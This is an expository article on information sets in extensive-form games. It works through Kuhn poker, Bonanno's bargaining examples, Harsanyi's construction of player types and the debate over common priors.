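# Information sets and decision nodes in games with hidden information

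## Game trees and decision nodes

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make decisions and each person's outcome depends on what all of them do, as in chess, market competition or auctions. The extensive form is a standard way to describe such a situation. It shows every course the game could take as a branching diagram called a game tree. A decision node is a point in the tree where a particular player has to choose an action. A chess player always knows which node the game has reached, because the board and all past moves are visible, but a poker player does not, because the opponent's cards are hidden. Game theorists group the decision nodes that a player cannot tell apart into an information set.

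A game tree starts from a single node, the root. Each branch represents one action and leads to another node, and play continues along the branches until it reaches a terminal node, where the game ends. Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, requires that no branch lead into the root and that exactly one branch lead into every other node, so only one route runs from the root to any given node. The full sequence of moves along that route is the node's history. Two chess positions that look identical on the board but were reached through different moves are therefore two different nodes. Since a node and its history determine each other, some writers, including Farina (2024) in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, call the nodes histories.

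Each non-terminal node has exactly one mover, who picks one of the branches leading out of it. The mover is usually a player. Theorists assign the nodes for random events, such as a shuffle or a roll of the dice, to a fictitious player called chance (or nature), which picks a branch according to fixed probabilities that everyone knows.

### Payoffs, expected utility and equilibrium

Each terminal node gives a payoff for each real player. This number measures how much the player likes that ending, and it need not be an amount of money. Bonanno calls a tree with only sums of money at its endings a "game-frame", which becomes a game when one adds how each player ranks those endings.

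Where chance has a hand in the result, a player must compare uncertain prospects. The usual yardstick is expected utility: multiply the payoff of each possible ending by its probability, then add up the products. One of Bonanno's examples uses three cards, one black and two red, shuffled and face down. Adele looks at the top card and tells Ben a colour, truthfully or not. Ben then guesses the card's real colour; Adele pays him $9 if he is right, and he pays her $9 if he is wrong. Suppose Ben guesses black whatever he hears. The card is black with probability 1/3, so Adele's expected gain is

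1/3 × (−9) + 2/3 × 9 = 3 dollars.

Using dollars as payoffs assumes that Adele is risk neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payout. For example, a gamble that pays $5 with probability 1/5, $15 with probability 2/5 and $25 with probability 2/5 has an average payout of $17, so a risk-neutral player prefers it to a certain $16. A cautious player might take the $16, and the payoffs in that player's game would have to reflect this preference.

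Adele's game with Ben is zero-sum, meaning that their payoffs add up to zero at every ending. Two-player poker is also zero-sum if nobody takes a cut of the pot.

A strategy is a player's plan for every situation in which that player might have to move. It may leave some choices to a random draw, as when a poker player bluffs one time in three. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against the other players' strategies. If Adele always tells the truth, Ben's best response is to guess the colour she names, and he wins $9 every time. If she always lies, his best response is to guess the other colour.

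A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. If Adele is truthful and Ben trusts her, they are not in equilibrium, because Adele would do better to start lying. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest a test for equilibrium, which is that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at once. The idea comes from Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, who proved that at least one equilibrium exists whenever each player has finitely many plans and may choose among them at random. He also observed that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Such a game therefore has a single *value*, the amount the first player wins or loses on average when both play as well as possible.

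### Solving a tree from the end

A game with no hidden information can be solved mechanically by backward induction. The method starts at a node where every branch leads straight to an ending. The player who moves there takes the branch with the best payoff for themselves, and the payoffs of that ending are written at the node, as though the game stopped there. The same step is then repeated at nodes whose branches all lead to endings or written payoffs, until it reaches the root. If a player is indifferent between two branches, either will do, and the game may then have more than one solution of this kind.

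In Bonanno's first example, Amy and Beth are dissolving a partnership worth $100,000. Amy, the senior partner, must offer either a 50-50 split or a 70-30 split in her own favor. Beth can accept the offer or reject it and go to court, where each of them pays $20,000 in fees and Amy gets 60% of the assets. Rejection leaves Amy with $40,000 and Beth with $20,000, whichever offer Amy made. The tree has three decision nodes, with Amy's at the root and one for Beth after each offer, and four endings.

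The analysis starts with Beth, who accepts the 50-50 offer because $50,000 is more than $20,000, and the 70-30 offer because $30,000 is more than $20,000. At her decision node, Amy chooses between $50,000 from a 50-50 offer and $70,000 from a 70-30 offer, so she offers 70-30 and Beth accepts.

That reasoning treats money as the payoff. Suppose instead that Beth thinks an equal split is the only decent one and would rather pay lawyers than agree to 70-30. The dollar amounts in the tree are the same, but Beth now rejects the greedy offer. Amy anticipates that this offer would leave her with $40,000, so she offers 50-50. The same procedure now gives a different answer, which is the practical reason Bonanno is so careful about payoffs. The example also shows that Amy must know how Beth ranks the outcomes and must count on Beth to act on that ranking.

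Backward induction finds only Nash equilibria, but it does not find all of them. In another of Bonanno's examples, a monopolist earns $5 million while a possible rival earns $1 million in some other business. If the rival enters the market, the monopolist can share it, at $2 million each, or start a price war that leaves both with nothing. Working backwards, the monopolist would share, so the rival enters. In a second equilibrium, the rival stays out because the monopolist would fight. Staying out is the rival's best response to that threat, and the monopolist loses nothing by making it if the rival stays out. Bonanno calls it an incredible threat, since a monopolist facing an actual entrant would not want to carry it out. It can still be part of a Nash equilibrium because play never reaches the node where the monopolist would have to act on it.

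Textbooks often credit backward induction to Ernst Zermelo, whose 1913 paper on chess contains what is usually counted as the first theorem of game theory. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, read the German original and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo mostly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He used an argument about repeated positions to conclude that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. The first proof by backward induction seems to be in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

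The method depends on Beth knowing which offer Amy has made. When Beth moves, she knows which node she is at, so she can pick the best branch there without considering the other node.

### Kuhn poker

Poker players do not have that knowledge. The game is also very large, with 2,598,960 possible five-card hands from a full pack. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn made the game small enough to compute every optimal strategy for both players by hand. The solution still includes bluffing, which many people had thought was a matter of psychology that mathematics could not explain.

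The pack has only a Jack, a Queen and a King, ranked from lowest to highest. (Kuhn numbered them 1, 2 and 3.) Each of the two players antes 1 chip. The dealer shuffles and gives each player one card, which only that player sees, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 moves first and can either check, which means staking nothing further, or bet 1 chip.

If Player 1 checks, Player 2 can check too or bet 1 chip. When both check, they turn over their cards and the higher card wins. When Player 2 bets, Player 1 must either fold, giving up the ante, or call, which means matching the bet and comparing cards. If Player 1 bets at the start, Player 2 has the same choice between folding and calling. Nobody can raise, so the betting has only five possible courses:

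| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | higher card wins 1 |
| check | bet | fold | Player 2 wins 1 |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | Player 1 wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

The results are net winnings. After a bet and a call, the pot holds 4 chips, but the winner put in 2 of them, so the result is 2.

At the root, chance deals the cards in one of six ways: JQ, JK, QJ, QK, KJ or KQ, with Player 1's card written first. Each deal has probability 1/6 and leads to four decision nodes. Player 1 has one at the opening and another after checking and facing a bet, and Player 2 has one after a check and one after a bet. The tree therefore has 24 decision nodes, 12 for each player. The betting can go five ways after each deal, so there are 30 terminal nodes.

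Given a strategy for each player, a player's expected payoff is the average of their payoffs over all the deals. Suppose Player 1 bets with every card and Player 2 calls only with the King. In the two deals that give Player 2 the King, Player 1 loses 2. In the other four, Player 2 folds and Player 1 wins 1. Player 1's expected payoff is (4 × 1 − 2 × 2)/6 = 0.

Player 2 can improve on that by also calling with the Queen. Player 1 then wins 2 chips in the deal KQ and loses 2 in the deal JQ, instead of winning 1 in each, and Player 1's average drops to −1/3 of a chip per deal. This is Player 2's best response to an opponent who always bets. Calling with the Jack as well would turn Player 2's losses of 1 chip into losses of 2.

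We can try to solve this game from the end, as with Amy and Beth. Suppose Player 1 has a Queen and has checked, and Player 2 has bet. If the deal was QK, folding loses 1 and calling loses 2. If the deal was QJ, folding loses 1 and calling wins 2. Backward induction therefore gives a fold at the QK node and a call at the QJ node. But Player 1 has seen a Queen and then a bet in both cases, so Player 1 can't tell which node they are at and can't follow this strategy. As Farina notes, the deals QK and QJ look the same to Player 1 from the first move.

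## Information sets and the information partition

The two nodes that Player 1 cannot tell apart, one from the deal QK and one from the deal QJ, form an information set. All the nodes in an information set belong to the same player. Game tree diagrams usually join these nodes with a dashed line.

The formal definition starts with all of a player's decision nodes and divides them into groups. A player's information partition is a collection of information sets that meets these conditions:

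- No information set is empty.
- Each of the player's decision nodes belongs to exactly one information set.
- Any two nodes in the same information set offer the same actions.

Each player has a partition of this kind. Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, instead first partitions all the non-terminal nodes together and then assigns each set one mover, either a player or chance. This gives the players the same partitions, since a set can't contain nodes of two different players.

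Each information set contains only one player's decision nodes, because the player who has to move knows that it is their turn. A set containing one of Player 1's nodes and one of Player 2's would not represent either player's uncertainty.

All nodes in an information set must have the same available actions. Suppose that Player 2 holds the Queen and did not hear whether Player 1 checked or bet. Player 2 can check or bet after a check, and can fold or call after a bet. If the dealer asks Player 2 to choose between folding and calling, Player 2 knows that Player 1 bet, so the two nodes cannot belong to the same information set. Farina gives the same reason, that players always know which actions are available to them.

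The two nodes can share an information set only if the player has the same actions available at each. Having the same number of branches is not enough, since both nodes here have two. To model a Player 2 who missed the betting, a theorist could redescribe the actions as "put in a chip" and "put in nothing", which are possible after either a check or a bet. Player 2 could then put in a chip without knowing whether it counted as a bet or a call.

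### The twelve information sets of Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, the only thing a player doesn't know is which of the other two cards the opponent has. Every information set therefore contains two nodes, and the 24 decision nodes form 12 information sets, six for each player. The deals in this table again list Player 1's card first.

| Player to move | Own card | Betting so far | Possible deals | Actions |
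|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Jack | none | JQ, JK | check, bet |
| Player 1 | Queen | none | QJ, QK | check, bet |
| Player 1 | King | none | KJ, KQ | check, bet |
| Player 1 | Jack | check, bet | JQ, JK | fold, call |
| Player 1 | Queen | check, bet | QJ, QK | fold, call |
| Player 1 | King | check, bet | KJ, KQ | fold, call |
| Player 2 | Jack | check | QJ, KJ | check, bet |
| Player 2 | Queen | check | JQ, KQ | check, bet |
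| Player 2 | King | check | JK, QK | check, bet |
| Player 2 | Jack | bet | QJ, KJ | fold, call |
| Player 2 | Queen | bet | JQ, KQ | fold, call |
| Player 2 | King | bet | JK, QK | fold, call |

When Player 1 holds the Queen after a check and a bet, Player 1 knows the rules of the game, including the whole tree and both players' partitions, and knows which information set the game has reached. Player 1 lacks only the knowledge of which of the set's two nodes the game is at, and so must play the same way at both.

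A player therefore chooses an action for each information set, not for each node. *Information set*, an encyclopedia entry by Vrublevskaya, describes a player as choosing one action for all the positions in the set, although the choice takes effect only at the position the game is actually in. Player 1 could choose randomly between folding and calling, but the probabilities would have to be the same at both nodes. Each player in Kuhn poker thus has six decisions to plan instead of twelve. With two actions for each decision, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible plans, whereas a player who could see both cards would have 2¹² = 4,096.

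Farina shows the same thing by redrawing Kuhn poker as Player 1 sees it. In this drawing, each information set becomes a single point because Player 1 cannot tell its nodes apart.

An information set lists the possible nodes without giving their probabilities. Strass's example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A guest picks a door, the host opens one of the others to show a goat, and the guest may then stay or switch. At the start, the guest's information set has three nodes, one for each place the car could be. If the guest picks door 1 and the host opens door 2, two nodes remain, with the car behind door 1 or door 3. Switching wins with probability 2/3, because the guest's first pick was right with probability only 1/3. The partition is the same if the guest mistakenly thinks the two doors are equally likely.

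### Changing who sees what

Farina suggests three changes to the rules of Kuhn poker that affect only what the players see. The changes keep the tree's 24 decision nodes, actions and payoffs, but group the nodes into different information sets.

Suppose first that the dealer tells Player 1 which card Player 2 holds. The two cards and the betting determine the node, so each of Player 1's 12 nodes is now its own information set. Player 2 has learned nothing and still has the same six sets. Player 1 can now fold the Queen against the King and call with it against the Jack, as in the backward induction solution. Player 2 can no longer bluff successfully with the Jack after a check, because Player 1 knows that Player 2 has the lower card and will call.

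Now suppose that Player 1 has no such help, but Player 2 may not look at their own card. Player 2 knows only whether Player 1 checked or bet, and all six deals are possible in either case, so Player 2's 12 nodes form two sets of six. Player 2 therefore cannot call with the King and fold the Jack. Against an opponent who always bets, Player 2 could win an average of 1/3 of a chip per deal in the original game. Without seeing the card, Player 2 can at best break even against that opponent, by calling every time.

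In Farina's remaining version, Player 1 may look at their own card only after deciding to check. Player 1 has seen nothing at the opening, so all six opening nodes belong to one information set. If Player 1 checks, looks, and then faces a bet, the nodes form three sets of two, as in the original game. Player 2's partition does not change. If Player 1 bets, they don't get to look, but this doesn't affect the partition because they have no more decisions in that hand. Checking has the new advantage of letting Player 1 see the card before deciding whether to risk a second chip.

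| Rules | Player 1's information sets | Player 2's information sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 6 of two nodes | 6 of two nodes | 12 |
| Player 1 learns Player 2's card | 12 of one node | 6 of two nodes | 18 |
| Player 2 does not see their own card | 6 of two nodes | 2 of six nodes | 8 |
| Player 1 looks only after checking | 1 of six nodes, 3 of two nodes | 6 of two nodes | 10 |

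One partition is *finer* than another if it splits up the other's sets, and *coarser* if it merges them. A player with a finer partition can tell more nodes apart. When the dealer tells Player 1 the opponent's card, Player 1's partition becomes finer, and when Player 2 has to play without looking, Player 2's becomes coarser.

### The partition as a relation between nodes

A partition can also be described as a relation between nodes, where x ~ y means that x and y are in the same information set, so a player at x cannot rule out being at y. Strass points out that this is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Conversely, any equivalence relation on a player's decision nodes partitions them.

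These properties amount to assumptions about knowledge. In *Synchronic information, knowledge and common knowledge in extensive games*, Battigalli and Bonanno (1999) define a player as knowing something at a node if it is true at every node the player cannot tell apart from that one. When Player 1 holds the Queen and faces a bet, Player 1 knows that Player 2 does not hold the Queen, because that is true in both QJ and QK. Player 1 doesn't know that Player 2 holds the King, because that is false in QJ.

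Reflexivity means that x ~ x, so players never rule out the node they are at. Everything a player knows is therefore true. A player may wrongly suspect a bluff, but a mistaken guess is not knowledge under the partition.

Symmetry means that if x ~ y, then y ~ x. If Player 1 cannot rule out QJ when the deal is QK, then Player 1 cannot rule out QK when the deal is QJ. Suppose that Player 2 always winces on seeing a Jack, and that Player 1 knows this. When the deal is QJ, Player 1 sees the wince and rules out the King. When the deal is QK, there is no wince, and symmetry requires Player 1 to notice this and rule out the Jack. A player who learned from winces but not from their absence would not have a partition.

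Transitivity means that if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z. It would fail if the three cards were shades of gray instead of a Jack, Queen and King, and Player 1 could tell light from dark but could not tell either from medium. The opening nodes with the medium card would then have to be in one set with the light ones and in another with the dark ones, which a partition does not allow. Player 1 could also know something without knowing that they know it. With the light card, they would know that the card is not dark, but they could not rule out holding the medium card, and with the medium card they would not know this.

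Transitivity removes this possibility. Together with symmetry, it also implies that players who do not know something know that they don't know it. Critics of the model have objected that real people don't judge their own knowledge this accurately.

### What players know between their turns

A player's information partition covers only that player's own decision nodes. Battigalli and Bonanno point out that this leaves some simple questions about a game unanswerable.

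Suppose that Player 2 has bet and Player 1 is deciding whether to call. In the usual game, Player 2 does not know Player 1's card at that moment. If the dealer secretly showed Player 2 the card just after the bet, the 12 information sets would stay the same, because Player 2 has no more decisions to make in that hand. The standard description of the game therefore fits both versions. The difference can matter if the two play another hand, because Player 2 would have learned whether Player 1 checks with strong cards.

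Battigalli and Bonanno close this gap by extending each player's partition to all the nodes of the tree. The extended partition must agree with the player's existing information sets. Players must also remember their own choices and what they knew, and must know how many moves have been made. Several partitions usually meet these conditions, and Battigalli and Bonanno show how to find the finest one, in which players know as much as they can without changing the original information sets. In Kuhn poker, Player 2 learns the card right after betting under this partition.

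### Perfect information

A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node. Chess is an example, and so is the bargaining between Amy and Beth over their partnership. Choosing an action for an information set is then the same as choosing it for a node, which is why backward induction works in such games.

The condition applies to all players. If the dealer tells Player 1 the opponent's card in Kuhn poker, Player 1 always knows the node, but the game doesn't have perfect information because Player 2's information sets still contain two nodes each. If the dealer turned both cards face up, each of the 24 decision nodes would be in its own information set, and backward induction would solve the game. The player with the lower card would never call a bet, and bluffing would be pointless because the opponent would see the card and call. The player with the higher card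 would win 1 chip in every deal.

A game of perfect information can include chance. In backgammon, both players see every roll of the dice, so they always know which node they are at, although neither knows what the next roll will be. Strass notes that chance and hidden information can each occur without the other.

### From von Neumann and Morgenstern to Kuhn

Von Neumann and Morgenstern already used partitions to describe what players know in their 1944 book. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger explain in *Large extensive form games* that von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the tree as a collection of sets of endings, rather than starting from a drawing. Each node is the set of endings that are still possible. In Kuhn poker, the root is the set of 30 endings. The deal QK reduces this to five, a check by Player 1 reduces it to three, and a bet by Player 2 reduces it to two. Player 1's information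 set at that point covers four endings, two from QK and two from QJ.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed that players always know how many moves have been made. Battigalli and Bonanno give the exact condition that any two nodes in the same information set have the same number of predecessors, the nodes that come before them on the path from the root. Kuhn poker meets this condition because the nodes in each information set share the same betting history.

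Kuhn introduced the definition in use today in a short note, *Extensive Games* (1950), and developed it in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953). He drew the game as a tree and required all nodes in an information set to have the same mover and the same number of branches. He numbered the branches so that a player could choose "branch 2" without knowing which node they were at. He also required that no path through the tree pass through the same information set twice, a condition that some later writers dropped to model forgetful players. But he did not require players to know how many moves there had been.

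Sometimes this makes little difference. In one of Battigalli and Bonanno's examples, Player 1 can either hand the move straight to Player 2 or make a second choice first, and Player 2 cannot tell which has happened. Player 2's information set then contains one node with one predecessor and another with two. Adding a dummy move to the shorter route, made by an extra player with only one option, restores the older condition.

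This repair does not always work. Strass describes an employer who invites one of two candidates, A and B, to take a job, and invites the other if the first refuses. Neither candidate knows whether they were the first choice. One of B's possible nodes comes right after the employer's first invitation, and the other comes after an invitation to A, a refusal, and a new invitation. Dummy moves can't make each candidate's two nodes equally deep, because A's node comes before B's on one route and after it on the other. Kuhn's definition can handle this game, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

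In *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory*, Bonanno (2004) identifies a drawback of the extra generality. He shows when the players' partitions can be extended to every node so that players always remember what they knew earlier: the game must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition, and players must also remember what they knew at their own earlier decision nodes. The employer's game fails the first requirement. A candidate who had to wait while the employer approached someone else could remember the wait when the invitation came, and conclude that they were the second choice. The game as drawn makes sense only if the candidates cannot tell how much time has passed.

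## Hidden moves, hidden cards and unknown payoffs

A player may be unable to tell two nodes apart because an opponent moved unseen or because a chance move dealt a card face down. A player may also be unsure of the opponent's payoffs, but game theorists had no good way to represent this uncertainty with information sets until the late 1960s.

### An opponent's hidden move

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, and cover it with a hand. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, and Player 2 wins 1 if they differ. The players choose at the same time, but only one player moves at each node of a game tree, so the tree has to show one of them moving first.

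Suppose Player 1 moves at the root. The branches for heads and tails lead to two decision nodes for Player 2. Player 2 has not seen the coin, so the two nodes form one information set. If Player 1 plays heads with probability p, Player 2's expected payoff from tails is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and from heads it is 1 − 2p. One of these is positive unless p = 1/2, so Player 1 can avoid an average loss only by playing heads half the time. The same reasoning applies to Player 2. In equilibrium both choose at random with equal probabilities, and the value of the game is 0.

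The tree could also start with Player 2, and Player 1 would then have the information set with two nodes. Each player would still have the same two plans, heads and tails, and each pair of plans would still give the same payoffs, so the equilibrium would not change. The order of moves in a tree therefore need not match their order in time. Player 2 could choose the next day, as long as Player 1's coin stayed covered. The order matters if Player 2 sees Player 1's coin before choosing, because the information set then splits into two single nodes and Player 2 wins every time.

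### A hidden move by chance

If a coin tossed under a cup replaces Player 1's choice, Player 2 still has one information set with two nodes, but the probabilities are now fixed and known to everyone. If the coin is bent and lands heads 60% of the time, Player 2 plays tails and wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A human Player 1 who played heads 60% of the time would lose as much, but would have a reason to play heads less often.

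At the start of Kuhn poker, Player 1 is like someone guessing the result of the coin toss. If Player 1 holds the Queen, Player 2 is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King, because only the shuffle has happened. Once Player 2 has bet, the probabilities also depend on how often Player 2 bets with each card.

### Harsanyi's construction

In both cases, the players know the whole tree, including the payoffs. Amy also knew Beth's payoffs when they divided their partnership, and her best offer depended on those payoffs. If Amy does not know whether Beth cares only about money or would rather go to court than accept an unequal split, she does not know the payoffs at the endings and cannot work backwards from them.

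A game has *incomplete information* when some player lacks information about its rules, which include the payoffs. It has *imperfect information* when some player lacks information about earlier moves, by the players or by chance. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, remarked that theorists had written a great deal about imperfect information but had made little progress with incomplete information. He blamed an apparent infinite regress. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, Player 1's choice depends on what Player 1 thinks Player 2's payoffs are, on what Player 1 thinks Player 2 thinks Player 1's payoffs are, and so on.

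Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding a move by chance at the start:

1. List the possible *types* of each player. A type covers whatever the others may not know about a player, such as their payoffs, their resources and their beliefs about the other players.
2. Assign a probability to each combination of types. All players know this joint distribution.
3. At the root, chance draws one combination from the distribution.
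4. Each player sees only their own type, and then play begins. The payoffs at each ending may depend on all the types.

A player's nodes that differ only in the other players' types now belong to the same information set. Uncertainty about payoffs has become uncertainty about the node, so the game has imperfect information, but everyone knows its rules. The regress does not arise, because anyone can use the one joint distribution to calculate each type's beliefs about the others and about their beliefs.

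Suppose Beth is either practical or proud, with probability 1/2 each. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, and Amy is risk neutral. A practical Beth gets 30 from accepting a 70-30 offer. A proud Beth values the same deal at only 10, less than the 20 she would have left after going to court. Chance draws Beth's type, Beth sees it, and Amy makes her offer without seeing it. Amy therefore has two decision nodes in one information set. Beth has four, each in its own information set, because she knows her type and has heard the offer.

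| Beth's type | Probability | Amy's payoff from offering 50-50 | Amy's payoff from offering 70-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 1/2 | 50 (Beth accepts) | 70 (Beth accepts) |
| Proud | 1/2 | 50 (Beth accepts) | 40 (Beth rejects) |

Amy can expect 50 from an even split and (70 + 40)/2 = 55 from the greedy offer, so she offers 70-30. More generally, if Beth is practical with probability p, the greedy offer has an expected payoff of 40 + 30p, which is more than 50 only when p is above 1/3.

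In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs or how much the other knows about its own costs. He puts four chance moves in the tree before the firms choose. Two set the firms' costs and finances, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm knows its own costs and what it has learned, and this information makes up its type.

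The method also covers uncertainty about what a player is able to do. Suppose Beth might not have the money to go to court. The tree can still give every type of Beth that option, with a payoff so low for the type who lacks the money that she never takes it.

The lottery that decides whether Beth is proud is fictional. Harsanyi conceded that the model is unrealistic here, since its players exist for a moment before they have any particular characteristics. He justified replacing the original game with one that includes the lottery by assuming that players are "Bayesian", meaning that they put probabilities on whatever they do not know and maximize their expected payoff. Such players use their personal probabilities exactly as they would use known frequencies, so the lottery does not change their choices. In Part II, *Bayesian Equilibrium Points* (1968), he showed that every Nash equilibrium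 of the new game gives an equilibrium of the original game, and conversely.

The economist Reinhard Selten suggested another version to Harsanyi, in which each type is a separate player. Amy would face a practical Beth and a proud Beth. Both would decide how to answer her, and a lottery would then pick whose answer counts.

### A poker hand is a type

Kuhn poker already has the form that Harsanyi's construction produces. Each player has three possible types, Jack, Queen and King, and the joint distribution comes from the shuffle:

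| | Player 2 has the Jack | Player 2 has the Queen | Player 2 has the King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has the Jack | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Player 1 has the Queen | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Player 1 has the King | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

The zeros mean that the types are not independent, since a player who holds the Queen knows that the opponent does not. Harsanyi allowed for this, and also for payoffs that depend on the other player's type, as they do when two poker players compare cards. A type is a player's *private state*, which is what that player knows and the others do not. The same mathematics applies to a hand of cards and to Beth's pride, but Amy's probabilities about Beth can't be checked by counting, as the probabilities of a deal can.

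### Perfect information and complete information

A game can lack either kind of information without lacking the other:

| | Complete information | Incomplete information |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect information** | Chess | Amy and Beth's bargaining, when Amy does not know Beth's type |
| **Imperfect information** | Kuhn poker | Harsanyi's two firms, when they set their prices simultaneously |

Amy and Beth's bargaining has perfect information because Beth hears Amy's offer and no move is hidden, but it has incomplete information because Amy does not know one of the payoff functions. The firms' game has incomplete and imperfect information because they do not know each other's costs or see each other's prices before choosing. These classifications describe the games before Harsanyi's construction, which turns both into games with complete but imperfect information, like Kuhn poker.

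### Must the players share a prior?

Harsanyi's second step requires the *common prior assumption*, under which each player's beliefs come from updating the same joint distribution on their own type. The assumption always holds for Amy and Beth, because only Amy is uncertain about anything and any value of p is allowed. It becomes restrictive when both players have private information.

Suppose that in Kuhn poker Player 1 always thinks the two unseen cards are equally likely to be the opponent's. Player 2 thinks the same when holding the Queen or the King, but with the Jack thinks the opponent is twice as likely to hold the King as the Queen. Each player knows how the other forms these beliefs. Write JQ for the deal that gives Player 1 the Jack and Player 2 the Queen, and similarly for the other deals. If one distribution produced all these beliefs, Player 1's beliefs would make JQ and JK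 equally likely, as well as QJ and QK, and KJ and KQ. Player 2's beliefs with the Queen and the King would make JQ and KQ equally likely, as well as JK and QK. All six deals would then have the same probability, but Player 2's belief with the Jack makes KJ twice as likely as QJ, so no single distribution can produce all these beliefs.

After they have looked at their cards, a bystander offers the two players a side bet on the deal:

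| Deal | JQ | JK | QJ | QK | KJ | KQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 pays Player 1 | −8 | 9 | 11 | −10 | −6 | 7 |

A minus sign means that Player 1 pays. Player 1 expects to win half a chip with any card; with the Jack, for example, the average of −8 and 9 is 1/2. Player 2 also expects to win half a chip with the Queen or the King, and (2 × 6 − 11)/3 = 1/3 of a chip with the Jack. Both players want the bet whatever card they hold, although it only moves chips from one to the other. The bystander could charge each of them 1/4 of a chip and make a certain profit.

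*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* discusses the general result that a common prior is missing exactly when some bet of this kind looks good to every player. Nau (1992), in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, used the same idea to defend the common prior assumption. If players reveal their probabilities by accepting gambles, and no outsider can make a sure profit from those gambles, their beliefs can be reconciled with a common prior. This seems to me too strong a demand on individual players. Neither poker player has accepted a bet that looks bad, and the sure loss falls on the two together.

 

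In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) objected that economists let people have their own utilities but not their own prior probabilities, even though the standard theory of expected utility derives both separately for each person. His strongest argument relies on a theorem from *Agreeing to disagree*, where Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

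The proof uses averaging. Suppose it is common knowledge that Player 1 gives an event probability 0.7. Then Player 1 would give it 0.7 after any private information compatible with what is common knowledge. Averaging over all that private information shows that the event has probability 0.7 conditional on the common knowledge alone. Player 2 has the same prior, so averaging Player 2's probability in the same way must also give 0.7. People often disagree openly and seem reasonable when they do, so Morris concluded that a model without such disagreement misses something important.

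Aumann held that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so any difference in their beliefs must come from different information. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objected that if a type is just a description of someone's present beliefs, there was never an earlier stage at which the players held a prior, and the common prior assumption has no clear meaning. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, addressed this problem by looking for conditions equivalent to a common prior that do not need an earlier stage. The side bet is a test of this kind, because it uses only what the players believe after seeing their cards.

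Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued for common priors by considering how people acquire their priors. Suppose only one of two siblings inherits a gene for optimism. Hanson requires a rational person's prior to match what they would believe if they began without knowing which priors they and others would get, and then found out. The optimist can then keep an optimistic prior only by thinking that they would have been less optimistic in a world where optimism was less accurate. But siblings inherit genes by chance, regardless of what the world is like. Siblings who accept this should therefore not let the gene make their priors differ. By the same argument, Player 2 should give up their pessimism about Jacks if it comes from a gene or from upbringing. Hanson's conclusion concerns what rational people should believe, so it is less useful for predicting what real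 negotiators will do.

Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, answered Morris by examining Aumann's proof, which requires more than a shared prior. The two people must also have common knowledge of which prior they share, that both update on it in the standard way, that neither ever learns a falsehood, and that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Lederman constructed cases where all these conditions hold but are not common knowledge, and the two people knowingly disagree. This protects the idea that rational people share a prior, but it does not help Harsanyi's model, where everyone knows the distribution and information partitions rule out both false knowledge and knowing something without knowing that one knows it.

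Games without a common prior can still have equilibria. In *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, Kojevnikov and Song (2025) proved that a Bayesian equilibrium exists in a wide class of these games if the players' beliefs meet a condition called absolute continuity. The condition requires some distribution with independent types such that any event it gives probability zero also has probability zero under every player's beliefs. Games with finitely many types always meet this condition, including poker with the gloomy Player 2. It can fail when types vary continuously and it is common knowledge that the players' types are identical.

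Without a common prior, the players in a zero-sum game may use different probabilities, so their expected payoffs need not add up to zero. Both poker players, for example, expected to gain from the side bet. The game then no longer has a single value that one player expects to win and the other to lose.

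## Strategies, memory and Kuhn's theorem

A player must play the same way at every node of an information set, so a strategy assigns choices to information sets rather than to individual nodes. A *pure strategy* specifies one action at each information set. According to *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022), Kuhn's 1953 paper defined a strategy as a choice at every decision node that stays constant within each information set.

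### How many plans there are

Each player's 64 plans in Kuhn poker are their pure strategies. Kuhn also counted 64 for Player 2, but only 27 for Player 1.

The difference comes from plans that make some of their own instructions irrelevant. With the King, Player 1 must choose whether to check or bet at the opening, and whether to fold or call after checking and facing a bet, which gives four combinations. The two that open with a bet lead to the same play against every opponent, because the hand then ends with Player 2's reply and the second decision never comes up. Merging them leaves three plans for the King: bet, check and fold to a bet, or check and call a bet. The Jack and the Queen also have three plans each, so Player 1 has 3³ = 27 in all.

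None of Player 2's plans merge, because Player 1's opening action determines whether Player 2 decides after a check or after a bet, and no plan of Player 2's can rule out either decision. Player 2 has four plans for each card, which gives 4³ = 64 in total. Player 1's longer list of 64 plans still matters to a theorist who asks what Player 1 would do after checking by mistake.

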